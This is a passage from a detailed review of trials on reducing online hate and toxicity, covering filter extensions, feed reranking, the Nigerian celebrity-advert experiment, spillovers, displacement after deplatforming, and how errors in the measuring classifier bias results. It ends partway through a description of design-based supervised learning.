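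Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as evidence that toxicity is contagious. A simpler explanation is that people can't reply in kind to posts they never saw. In a survey after the trial, the two groups gave similar ratings of how toxic seven sample posts were, which fits the simpler explanation. The filter doesn't seem to have changed people's standards, so they might well have gone back to posting as before once they saw toxic posts again.

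The same survey asked how much people would pay, or want to be paid, to use the extension for another month. The treatment group didn't value it significantly more than the control group, whose extension had hidden nothing. The two groups' well-being didn't differ significantly either. Only about half of the participants answered, so the survey could have missed modest benefits.

### Why do people look at posts they dislike?

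People used Facebook less without toxic posts, but they may not enjoy those posts, just as people who slow down to look at a car crash may not enjoy seeing it. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) connects the trial to older work in social psychology, which found that negative events and emotions have an outsized influence on behaviour.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in a separate survey experiment, in which 4,120 Americans copied out two short posts as practice for a longer job. The second post was either toxic or a milder version with a similar structure. Participants could click to see the comments under it, but this was unpaid. They then named the lowest payment they would accept to copy out 100 more posts.

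| Toxic post | Milder version | Difference in clicks on comments | Difference in payment wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of hatred for Black people | "I hate Mondays" | +9.4 points (5.3 to 13.5) | +$0.62 ($0.03 to $1.21) |
| An insult with a swear word | "You are very misguided" | +2.8 points (−1.3 to 6.9) | +$0.03 (−$0.55 to $0.62) |

The hateful post made people more likely to open the comments, even though they found it less entertaining than the post about Mondays (24 out of 100, compared with 35). If anything, they wanted more money to read further posts. So more clicks don't mean people are better off.

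The evidence on payment is weak because the difference wasn't significant among people who passed all the comprehension checks. The evidence on clicks is stronger, but it comes from one hateful sentence, and someone who comes across open racism during a dull typing job may well want to know whether anybody objected. Still, this is the only part of the research that separates hate speech from ordinary rudeness, and the effect on curiosity appeared to be larger for hate speech.

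### Could the delay have put people off?

The extension might also have made the sites slightly more annoying to use. Posts that flicker and vanish could drive people away regardless of their content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2026), in *Perception of browser extension*, registered an experiment on this in January. They planned to have 1,500 people use Facebook for five minutes, in three groups:

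- The extension does nothing.
- It hides about 5% of posts and comments at random, each after 0.4 seconds (the typical delay in the trial).
- It hides the same share, each after 1.3 seconds (close to the slowest 5% in the trial).

Participants were to rate the experience, name a price for doing it again and report whether they noticed a delay. According to the 2026 mental health paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, neither hiding content nor the longer delay affected user experience.

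This is somewhat reassuring, but a small irritation has little time to build up in five minutes, and the researchers calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. In the original trial, people used the filter for six weeks, and their engagement fell by only 0.05 standard deviations.

### Why did Nextdoor's filters change nothing?

Grüning and Katsaros found no detectable change in behaviour when Nextdoor hid offensive posts, in trials with 100,000 people each. It is tempting to trust the larger trials. However, the two teams tested such different amounts of filtering that both could easily be right:

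| | Extension trial | Nextdoor's second trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 742 | 100,000 |
| Typical participant | A desktop user who spent 57 minutes a day on the three sites | A member who hadn't visited in the past month |
| Score at which the filter acted | Above 0.3 | 0.70 or more |
| Toxic share of what people would have seen | 6.6% | About 0.06% of posts and 0.24% of comments |
| Toxic items hidden per person | About 800 in six weeks | About 0.25 in 60 days |

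The extension hid about 3,000 times as many items per person. On Facebook alone it hid three or four a day, and time spent there fell by 9%. If the effect is proportional to the number of hidden items, time spent on Nextdoor should have fallen by about 0.01%, which no trial of this kind could detect.

The lower threshold explains only a little of the gap. Removing the toxic 6.6% cut the average score of what people saw from 0.064 to 0.017, so the removed items must have averaged about 0.7. A large share of them would also have exceeded Nextdoor's threshold, assuming the two classifiers' scores are roughly comparable. Most of the gap comes from differences between the sites and in how much people used them.

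Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues were also much more likely to detect a change in people's own posts, because they averaged the scores of everything people wrote instead of counting offensive comments, which were very rare on Nextdoor.

Nextdoor's results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen on X. The extension trial's results could still be wrong, because its margins of error are wide.

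### Feeling worse without it

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that a gentler feed was bad for the people reading it in their mental health trial, run during the 2024 American election campaign and again in mid-2025. Their extension hid text on Facebook, X and Reddit if Perspective API scored it above 0.33. This cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%.

After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval 0.05 to 0.25). The difference was 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points, from about 31%.

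In this trial, unlike the earlier one, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random for half of the control group. Those people's mental health was no worse than that of people whose extension hid nothing, so the harm, if it is real, came from hiding toxic posts in particular.

The researchers think the reason is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Toxic posts often come from friends and allies. Depending on the site, 37% to 48% of the toxic political posts favoured the user's own party, and 9% to 15% favoured the other one. Someone who loses these posts no longer sees their own side taking part in the argument. The evidence for the loneliness explanation is weaker than for the main result, because only the second wave of participants answered the loneliness questions both before and after.

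The main result also calls for caution. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the analysis. The increase in moderate symptoms also looks too big for such a small change in the average. At the start, about 4% of participants scored exactly at the cutoff for moderate depression. If everyone's score had risen by one point, perhaps 4% would have crossed the cutoff, but the reported increase for depression is 10 percentage points. Either the filter mainly affected people close to the cutoff or chance has inflated the figure.

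Extension users' well-being didn't change significantly in two other trials, the 2022 trial and a much larger one of reordered feeds, though neither survey focused as much on anxiety and depression. Researchers should repeat the mental health trial before anyone warns the public about toxicity filters.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or filtering posts from friends less strictly than posts from celebrities and institutions. An extension could do either, but their trial tested only hiding posts.

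### Moving posts instead of hiding them

The larger trial is the work of Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, their extension changed the feeds of Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X. They analysed 9,386 people, whom they had randomly assigned to a control group or to one of five new feeds:

- Posts move up if they display qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
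- The same, but posts also move down for insults, identity attacks, moral outrage and the like.
- Posts that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans replace some political posts.
- Posts that both parties might find valuable replace some political posts.
- The feed includes extra stories from reliable news organisations.

The study's main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party than the other one. Across all five feeds it fell by 0.03 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the new feeds would be less polarised than one from the control group about 51% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they cooled towards their own.

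The feed that moved toxic posts down did slightly better than average, with a reduction of 0.042 standard deviations. The feed that only moved good posts up had no significant effect. The difference between the two feeds was not significant, so the trial can't show that moving toxic posts down helped.

Even the overall reduction is uncertain, because Stray and colleagues planned to test ten outcomes. If the feeds had changed none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. But the estimates for all five feeds were in the same direction, and an earlier trial found something similar.

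In that trial, which Piccardi and colleagues summarise in their guide, 1,256 people used altered X feeds for ten days before the same election. A language model scored political posts for anti-democratic content, and the extension moved high-scoring posts up for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts became less polarised, by about 2 degrees, and temporarily felt less angry and sad. People who saw more of them changed in the opposite direction. Because the effects were opposite, the posts were probably the cause, rather than simply having an altered feed.

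Reordering posts seems to reduce engagement less than hiding them does. In the larger trial, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for the feed that demoted toxic posts.

Both trials, however, measured attitudes rather than hate. A person who feels two degrees warmer towards Republicans may still post slurs about immigrants. Stray and colleagues also measured support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side, which are somewhat more closely related to hatred, and found no significant change in either. They also collected 1.2 million of the participants' posts and comments, so they could check whether the new feeds changed how hateful these were.

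Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered *Social Media Toxicity and Political Attitudes*, a companion to the mental health trial, to ask the same participants whether members of the other party seem less evolved than other people and when it is acceptable to harass members of that party online.

### Who installs an extension, and who keeps it

All of these results come from people who agreed to let researchers record their social media activity, usually in return for a small payment or a chance to win a gift card. Democrats and people who lean Democratic were overrepresented, making up 62% of participants in the ranking trial and about 70% in the mental health trial, compared with an estimated 45% of X's American users.

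Many of them didn't last:

| Trial | People at the start | People in the main analysis | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity hiding, 2022 | 742 | About 660 | 89% |
| Mental health | 1,394 | 664 | 48% |
| Ranking challenge | 17,095 | 9,386 | 55% |

The first trial looks best partly because it counted only the 742 people who had already kept the extension for two weeks, which leaves out anyone who tried it and quickly gave up. In the ranking trial, 16,823 people completed the first survey and only 3,739 completed the last.

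Stray and colleagues found no significant differences in dropout rates between the treatment and control groups, which makes the comparison between the groups more believable. But the researchers excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week. If a new feed annoyed some people so much that they removed the extension after two days, they are missing from the results. An intention-to-treat analysis would have included them.

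Drop-out is also evidence about the tools, because a filter helps only while it is installed. Nearly half of the people who installed the ranking extension either removed it within a week or never completed a survey, even though they had signed up for a study.

Most participants also hadn't asked for a toxicity filter, because the recruiters hid its purpose, whereas people who seek out Tune or Uli have already decided that they want to see less abuse. In the 2022 trial, the effects on engagement and on people's own posts were larger for those who had been seeing more toxic content, so the average effect may not apply to people who receive a lot of abuse.

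The typical participant in the mental health trial stopped seeing angry posts about politics, many from their own side. A woman who gets slurs from strangers every day might be relieved to stop seeing those. People who are being attacked have the most obvious reason to install a filter, but none of these trials specifically recruited them.

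## Do effects reach people who were never shown the intervention?

When a prompt leads someone to delete an insult instead of sending it, the target has nothing to answer, and an argument that would have drawn in others may never start. Researchers call effects on people who never saw the intervention "spillovers". They may be the main benefit of a prompt or warning, because no platform can reach everyone who posts hate. They also make the intervention's effect harder to measure, because the control group uses the same platform and its behavior may change too.

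A large trial in Nigeria looked for spillovers. Adverts asking people not to post ethnic hate reduced hateful posts by about 2.5% among the people assigned to see them. The evidence that the effect spread to anyone else is much weaker.

### How spillovers distort a trial

Suppose a platform shows a message to half of its users, who then write 8 hateful posts a month each instead of 10. The result of the trial depends on what the other half does:

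| What happens to the control group | Posts per person, treatment | Posts per person, control | Difference between groups | Real fall in the platform's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| It reads less hate and writes less | 8 | 9 | 11% | 15% |
| It takes up quarrels the others dropped | 8 | 11 | 27% | 5% |

The intervention appears most effective in the last row, even though it did the least good there, because hate moved to other people and the control group got worse, which widened the gap between the groups. When restraint spreads, the control group improves too, and the gap shrinks.

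This bias is small if the trial covers a tiny part of the platform. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalised feed with random posts for 1% of the users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. Few users there follow one another, so the control group had little chance to notice any change in the treated users' behaviour. But such a small trial can't show what would happen if everyone got the intervention.

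The usual remedy is to randomise groups of connected people, a method that Facebook researchers helped develop in *Graph cluster randomization* (2013). Researchers use software to map who interacts with whom and find clusters of people who interact mostly with each other. They then randomly assign whole clusters to treatment or control, so most of a treated person's contacts also get the intervention, and most of a control person's contacts don't. In the simulations in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014), this greatly reduced the bias, especially where people formed tight groups and influenced each other strongly.

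Randomizing whole clusters of connected people can't completely remove the bias from spillover. *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design* (2020) points out that dividing a connected network always leaves some links between clusters. Using fewer, larger clusters leaves fewer links, but it also makes random assignment less likely to balance the treated and control groups. For example, one treated cluster might be mostly Democrats from Oklahoma, and one control cluster mostly Republicans from New York.

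### The Nigerian trial

For *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues used this method on X. Unlike most of the trials in earlier sections, theirs measured hate speech specifically. They set it up as follows:

1. A classifier trained on Nigerian posts scored 1.7 billion posts. The researchers looked for people who had posted, reposted or liked at least two that scored above 0.9 for hate and appeared to target an ethnic group. They checked 50 of these people by hand, and about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate.
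2. They mapped who mentioned or reposted whom and divided 80,154 people into 4,253 clusters, an average of about 19 people each. Chance assigned each cluster to treatment or control.
3. They then switched each person to the other group with a probability of 18%. This gave some people in the control group many treated contacts, and some people in the treatment group few. Without that variation, they couldn't have separated the effect of seeing the adverts from the effect of having contacts who saw them.
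4. For 20 weeks from November 2023, they paid X to show the treatment group a 42-second video in which seven singers, actors and other celebrities from several ethnic groups asked Nigerians to stop posting hate. If someone liked or reposted the advert, the researchers withdrew it, so that it wouldn't reach that person's followers in the control group.

The third step partly undid the second. Two people in the same cluster ended up in the same group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if each person had been assigned independently at random.

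The analysis covers the 73,136 people whose accounts stayed active and accessible. Account losses were similar in both groups. During the campaign, hateful posts and reposts were 2.5% lower in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval roughly 0.2% to 4.9%). People had averaged 3.9 such posts and reposts a month before the campaign, so the reduction averages about one per person every ten months.

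The 2.5% is an average of changes on a logarithmic scale, so a 10% cut by someone who writes 20 hateful posts a month counts about as much as a 10% cut by someone who writes 200. The figure therefore describes the change in a typical participant's behavior better than the change in the total amount of hate.

### The effect on people who saw the video

X's advertising system delivered the video to only 45.8% of the treatment group. If the campaign had no effect on the rest, the group's 2.5% reduction in hateful posts must have come entirely from the users it reached, whose hateful posts fell by about 5.5% (2.5% / 0.458).

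The calculation assumes that the video advert affected only the people who saw it, but the trial was designed to look for effects on other people too. If some people posted less hate because their contacts had seen the advert, the calculation wrongly attributes their improvement to the people who saw it. The 5.5% also applies only to the people to whom X's system showed the advert, who probably used the site more than the others. They received the advert an average of 52 times.

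*Smith Researcher Shows Celebrity Messages Reduce Online Hate* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) reports that people who received the messages cut their hate speech by "2.5% to 5.5%". The 2.5% figure is for everyone assigned to the campaign and the 5.5% figure is for those who saw it, so these are two separate estimates rather than a range.

The campaign cost about $7,500 a month. If the average participant made 0.1 fewer hateful posts or reposts a month, preventing each one cost roughly $2. Jahani and colleagues estimate that the campaign cost 71% less than ordinary moderation per percentage point of hate reduced, but they compare a share of the participants' hate with a share of all the hate on a platform. They also count the entire cost of moderators, who spend much of their time on other things.

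### Less hate or less of everything?

Total posting fell by 4.6%, more than hateful posting did, though the difference isn't statistically significant. The average participant had been posting or reposting 417 times a month. If these estimates are right, the campaign led that person to post about 19 fewer times a month, and only 0.1 of those posts would have been hateful.

So the trial provides no evidence that people's posts became less hateful on average. They may just have used X less, perhaps because they were tired of seeing the same advert. The same doubt applies to the empathy replies that Hangartner and colleagues tested. In Nigeria, an unrelated video might have had the same effect, which the researchers could have tested by showing one to a third group just as often.

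A second doubt is that the treatment group already appeared to be posting slightly less hate than the control group in October and November 2023, in the weeks before the campaign. Jahani and colleagues think that people who saw the video deleted recent posts, which would then be missing from the data. This is plausible, since some people delete tweets after a critical reply. But the groups may also have begun to differ by chance, in which case the video didn't cause all of the later difference.

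The researchers also report that about 75% of the effect lasted for the four months after the adverts stopped. They got this figure by measuring how closely the change in each person's hateful posts during the campaign predicted the change afterwards, using everyone in the trial rather than comparing the two groups.

This figure mostly measures how stable people's habits are. Someone in the control group who started a demanding job in December and posted less until August would raise it, even though they never saw the video. The figure could easily be 75% even if the effect of the adverts had vanished the day the adverts stopped. The groups' later posts, which the researchers also plot, are the right evidence on whether the effect lasted.

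The reduction was 3.2% among people whose posts had been less hateful than the median and a statistically insignificant 1.9% among the rest. Jahani and colleagues conclude that the campaign worked better on less hateful people, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The more hateful half also includes anyone with more than about one hateful post in 200, so we can learn little from the trial about people who post hate every day.

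### Did the effect spread?

The researchers first looked for spillovers among the participants themselves. They compared people in the control group whose contacts were mostly treated (at least 70%) with those whose contacts were mostly untreated, and found no difference.

Participants had little opportunity to influence one another. Only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants, and 78% of the accounts a person reposted in one month didn't appear among their reposts the next. The clusters were based on interactions at least four months old when the campaign began, so many of the people in them had probably stopped interacting by then. This result makes it less likely that spillovers distorted the main comparison, but it doesn't rule out restraint spreading among people who talk to each other regularly.

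The second place was among 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts participants had often shared. Participants had made at least 37% of the reposts each account received. By chance, the share of the audience in the treatment group varied between accounts. For each additional percentage point in that share, an account's hateful posts got 2.9% fewer reposts from participants and 2.1% fewer from everyone else. The drop among everyone else matters most for spillovers, but it wasn't quite significant (p = 0.075).

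The paper's most striking claim, that reposts of these accounts' hateful posts fell by about 53%, is an extrapolation from these small differences. It matches 2.9% multiplied by about 18 percentage points, which is roughly half of 37%. Two things are wrong with reading it as an observed drop:

- Chance put about half of the participants in the treatment group, so hardly any of the 400 accounts can have had an audience with no treated people in it. The trial compared accounts with somewhat more and somewhat fewer. The 53% assumes that the effect continues in a straight line all the way down to zero.
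- The 2.9% comes from a logarithmic scale, so the reductions should compound. Eighteen successive cuts of 2.9% add up to about 41%.

Even 41% is hard to believe, because people assigned to the video cut their own hateful reposts by only 2.6%. If a fifth of an account's audience reposts 2.6% less, the account should lose about 0.5% of its reposts.

Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system amplified the loss by showing an account's posts to fewer people once engagement dropped. They found no change in whether outsiders reposted before or after participants, which is some evidence against the simpler explanation that outsiders found the posts through participants. The treatment group also seems to have shifted towards accounts with more followers, so smaller accounts may have lost more than 0.5%. But the ranking system would still have to magnify the loss enormously, and nobody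 outside X can check whether it did.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers measure the audience. Giving more weight to reposts of more hateful posts seems at least as sensible, but when they did this, each percentage point reduced hateful reposts by only about 0.9%, and the effect was no longer significant. The number of people who stopped reposting an account's hate still rose significantly. Some spillover on these accounts is therefore possible, but it could be far smaller than 53%.

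### Replies and threads

When people outside the trial of Twitter's reconsider prompt answered qualifying replies from the treatment group, 2.9% of their answers were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group (p = 0.02). Katsaros and colleagues take this difference as evidence of a spillover.

The difference is small, and the two groups' replies aren't directly comparable. People in the treatment group cancelled 9% of their prompted replies, so the comparison includes only the ones they sent. The control group posted all of theirs, including those a prompt would have stopped. If people mostly cancelled replies that would have started a fight, the remaining ones would get milder answers even if revising a reply made no difference. The comparison would make the prompt look worse than it is if they mostly cancelled the milder ones.

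The percentage also leaves out the answers that cancelled replies would have received. Suppose every reply gets one answer. For every 100 qualifying replies, the control group would receive 3.1 offensive answers. The treatment group would send only 91 of those replies and receive 2.6 offensive answers, which is 15% fewer. Katsaros and colleagues conclude that sending fewer offensive tweets reduces the number people receive, but they measured only the percentage. They could have tested the claim by counting all the offensive replies each person in the trial received, whether or not that person cancelled anything.

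There is better evidence of spillovers within a single conversation. When Facebook deleted a violent comment in a short thread, other people broke the rules less in that thread and wrote about seven fewer comments there, according to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Later comments, including the original commenter's, fell from about 28 to 15. Much of the drop in rule-breaking may therefore have come from the argument ending early, which moderators probably want when the argument involves threats.

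### Does the hate go somewhere else?

In the business school's article, Jahani raises the opposite possibility, that if one user's hateful posts lose reach, the algorithm may show people someone else's instead. An intervention could then work on everyone who received it without changing how much hate readers see.

When Twitter removed accounts that spread false claims about COVID-19, the removals may have affected accounts that stayed up. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that related accounts then made up a larger share of the discussion. This is weak evidence on its own, because removing some accounts automatically increases the share of those that remain. But tweets from right-wing commentators also spread 88% more than before. The study isn't about hate, and it had no control group, so the political news of the time could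 explain the rise.

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations. On average, their remaining audience viewed and produced less hateful content, so the removals seem to have had the desired effect on people who were not removed themselves. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. They looked only at activity on Facebook, so some of these people may have followed the organisations to other platforms.

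Some people do move to other platforms. In Kalra's experiment, the users who had been seeing the most toxic posts viewed 23% fewer posts overall once their feeds became random, and reported spending more time on other platforms. Random posts are also duller, so these users may have left because they were bored rather than because they were looking for hate. In the browser-extension trial, people who saw less toxic text on three sites also spent more time on other sites.

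Most of the evidence on displacement comes from bans, which give people a much stronger reason to leave than a prompt does:

| What was shut down or banned | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Reddit's r/The_Donald and r/Incels | Fewer posts and users on their new websites, but more signs of toxicity among The_Donald's users |
| Reddit's GreatAwakening (a QAnon community) | On Voat, a Reddit imitation with few rules, toxic comments rose from 21% to 30% |
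| Reddit's FatPeopleHate | On Voat, toxic comments rose from 29% to 36% |
| Parler, for six weeks in 2021 | Gab and Rumble grew, and fringe platforms' total activity rose |
| Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment | Users moved to Telegram, then returned when the forum came back |

The first row comes from *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) and the next two from *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) tracked the browsing of 112,705 people, and *No Easy Way Out* (2023) followed Kiwi Farms. The Parler study measured activity and most of the others measured toxicity, so none of them directly shows how much hate speech moved.

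A community that becomes more toxic can still produce fewer toxic comments if it writes fewer comments overall. The toxic share of GreatAwakening's comments rose from 21% on Reddit to 30% on Voat, so its total number of toxic comments would fall if members wrote over 30% fewer comments on Voat than they had on Reddit. For FatPeopleHate, the drop would have to exceed about 19%. Reddit's moderators may also have removed some of the worst comments before they could be counted, which would make the increase on Voat look larger than it was.

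The newcomers may also have changed Voat for people who had nothing to do with the bans. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, examined six communities about topics such as jokes, games and technology. Toxicity in these communities doubled over the years of Reddit's bans, though in most months fewer than 5% of newcomers became central members. The researchers couldn't identify who had come from a banned community, so they counted everyone who arrived after a ban. Meanwhile, the number of established users fell from about 800 to 200, which would also have raised toxicity if the more polite ones left first.

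*Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cautions against inferring migration from what people wrote on Voat, since someone can complain about a Reddit ban without having moved because of it. After the GreatAwakening ban, talk about moderation policy rose modestly, but talk of moving did not clearly rise.

Voat was also tiny compared with Reddit, where the six matching communities had about 158 times as much activity. If both sites had started with the same share of toxic comments, a 0.6% fall in toxic comments on Reddit would have offset a doubling on Voat. That fall would benefit Reddit users, but it would do less for people targeted by a small group that has become more extreme.

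Nobody has done a similar calculation for milder interventions. The trials of prompts, warnings and replies counted posts on only one platform, so someone who cancelled an insult on Twitter and sent it on WhatsApp would have counted as a success.

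## What goes wrong when the classifier also measures success?

If someone responds to a prompt by misspelling a slur, the post is as hateful as before, but the classifier may no longer flag it. Researchers who count hateful posts with that same classifier will then record an improvement.

Several of the largest trials are vulnerable to this problem. Twitter used the same model and threshold to trigger its prompt and to count offensive replies. Nextdoor's second trial used Perspective API scores both to select which posts to hide and to measure how many offensive posts people saw and wrote. The Nigerian trial used one model to select participants and then to count their hateful posts.

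### How errors turn into effects

The share of posts that a classifier flags depends on the true share of hateful posts, its recall, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 5% of the control group's posts are hateful, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The measured rate is 4% + 0.95% = 4.95%. Here are four things that might happen in the treatment group:

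| In the treatment group | True rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Measured rate | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5% | 80% | 1% | 4.95% | None |
| Hate falls by a fifth | 4% | 80% | 1% | 4.16% | −16% |
| People disguise hateful words | 5% | 75% | 1% | 4.70% | −5% |
| Hate falls by 5%, but more people quote it in order to object | 4.75% | 80% | 1.2% | 4.94% | Almost none |

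In the second row, the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, which shrinks the measured difference between them. The true gap of 1 percentage point becomes 0.79 points because it is multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. In the third row, recall differs between the groups, and this is enough to create an apparent effect. In the last row, extra false positives hide a real effect.

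Harmless posts wrongly flagged as hate distort the results more when hate is rare. If only 0.29% of posts are hateful, as on Twitter, a 20% fall in hateful posts would look like a fall of less than 4%, because most flagged posts are harmless and their number hardly changes. Missed hateful posts distort the percentage change less. A classifier that finds half the hate in both groups and never flags a harmless post would still give the correct percentage change.

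A classifier's errors can make an effect look larger as well as harder to find, though researchers often assume they only do the latter, as Yildirim and colleagues did for their warnings. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) show why this assumption is unsafe in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. They used Perspective API to score 448,000 news-site comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. It agreed with the human labels 92% of the time, but its errors weren't random. It was more likely to wrongly flag comments in which people mentioned their own race or ethnicity.

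They then tested whether toxic comments got fewer likes, taking into account whether the writer mentioned their identity. They found a small but statistically significant link using Perspective API's labels, but no link using the human labels.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used classifiers to sort text. Most reported precision, recall or a similar measure, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors. Readers can't tell from an overall accuracy of 92% whether a classifier is equally accurate in both groups.

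### Did disguised replies inflate Twitter's result?

Some people responded to Twitter's prompt by putting asterisks in a swear word. At the rate Katsaros and colleagues found, this works out to about 0.08 disguised replies per person in the treatment group.

The measured reduction was 0.40 offensive replies per person, or 6.4%. If the classifier missed every disguised reply, the real reduction was about 0.32, or 5.2%. The 0.08 difference is uncertain because it is based on only 100 revisions, of which 18 merely disguised a swear word. If the true share of such revisions was 27%, the real reduction would be 4.6%. Those 100 revisions also came from the first week of the trial, and people may have disguised more words as they learned what set off the prompt.

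A harder case is someone who starts disguising offensive words with asterisks before pressing "Reply". That reply never triggers a prompt, so it doesn't appear among the revisions, and the person seems to have become more restrained. This could partly explain why people in the treatment group drafted 0.12 fewer qualifying replies.

But people also cancelled about 0.17 replies each, and those can't have been disguised unless people retyped them. The cancelled replies alone equal nearly 3% of the control group's offensive replies. Disguise may therefore have exaggerated the prompt's effect, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

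Twitter could have settled most of this by restoring the disguised words and scoring those replies again. To catch words that people disguised from the start, it would have needed human labels on a random sample of replies from both groups, including those the classifier scored low. The trial's outside annotators read only revised replies, all from the treatment group.

### Nextdoor and Nigeria

Grüning and Katsaros measured a 95% drop in views of offensive posts, which shows that Nextdoor's filter did what the company programmed it to do. If Perspective API recognises only half of the posts that members would find offensive, the filter spared them about 48% of those posts.

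Members' own reports provide a separate check. With the filter, people reported an average of 0.003 of the posts they saw, and without it 0.007. The gap was the same before the trial, so there is no sign that the filter reduced reports. But reports are so rare that the trial could have missed a large change. Grüning and Katsaros also counted how many of each person's posts other members reported, and found no effect. This agrees with the Perspective API result that people didn't write fewer offensive posts.

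The effect in the Nigerian trial was so small that a slight fall in the classifier's recall could produce the same result. If nearly all the flagged posts were truly hateful, a fall in recall from 80% to 78% would look like a 2.5% reduction in hate. But there is no particular reason to expect such a fall, because the celebrities' video didn't tell people which of their posts a classifier had flagged. They therefore had less information than Twitter's users did about what gets flagged.

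Classification errors could also make the trial understate the effect. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* quotes high-scoring posts such as "My hate for northern people keeps growing". Someone who had seen the video and told others to stop posting hate about northern people would use many of the same words, and the model might flag that post too. The researchers got similar results with other thresholds, but all the scores came from the same model.

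### Blind labels and second classifiers

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of posts from each group without knowing which group a post came from. The sample has to include posts the classifier didn't flag, because the disguised hate will be among them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hateful posts from 5% to 4.75%, researchers would need to label about 116,000 posts per group. If the starting rate were 0.29%, they would need to label more than two million per group to detect the same relative reduction of 5%.

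Measuring success with a second classifier that doesn't trigger the intervention is much cheaper. It may catch people who have learned to get past the first, but only if the two make different mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective API, was trained on datasets released by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective API, so the two probably share many errors.

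A language model can usually tell what a word with asterisks means, which makes it a promising second classifier. But using one also gives researchers more ways to get the result they want. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the new labels. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels.

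Newer models should do better than the ones in that study. But Baumann and colleagues also found that for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. Researchers should therefore choose the model and the exact prompt before they see any results.

### Correcting many machine scores with a few human labels

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average machine score for all posts. They then use a small random sample with human labels to measure how far off the machine is, and subtract the error:

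corrected rate = machine's rate for all posts − (machine's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Take the example in which treated users disguise words. Suppose people label 10,000 posts from each group, and the samples happen to match the full groups exactly:

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's rate for all posts | 4.95% | 4.70% |
| Posts the machine flags in the sample | 495 | 470 |
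| Posts people label hateful in the sample | 500 | 500 |
| Correction | +0.05 points | +0.30 points |
| Corrected rate | 5.00% | 5.00% |

The false reduction disappears only because each group has its own correction. Pooling the samples would have added 0.175 points to both groups and kept the false gap of 0.25 points. An accuracy check done before the trial, like Twitter's, has the same weakness because it can't detect errors that the intervention causes.

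Real samples won't match the groups exactly, so the corrected rate has a margin of error. For each group, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of the machine's errors ÷ labelled posts + variance of the machine's labels ÷ all posts)

With millions of posts in total, the second part is tiny, and the margin depends mostly on how often people and the classifier disagree. In the example, the margin for the difference between the groups is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points using human labels alone. Detecting a real fall from 5% to 4.75% would still take about 52,000 labels in each group, down from 116,000.

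When hate is rare, this simple correction can be worse than ignoring the machine. At a true rate of 0.29%, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the machine's many false flags would make the margin of error nearly twice as wide as with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by weighting the machine's scores, and the weight can fall to zero if they are useless. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the machine is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). In the 0.29% case, the best weight is about 0.19, which makes the margin about 8% narrower than with human labels alone.

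Researchers can do better if they label more of the posts that are likely to be hateful. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, describe a method called design-based supervised learning, which allows this as long as the researchers know each post's chance of selection. It works as follows:

1. A model predicts how likely each post is to be hateful.
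2. Researchers select some posts for human labelling, each with a known probability.
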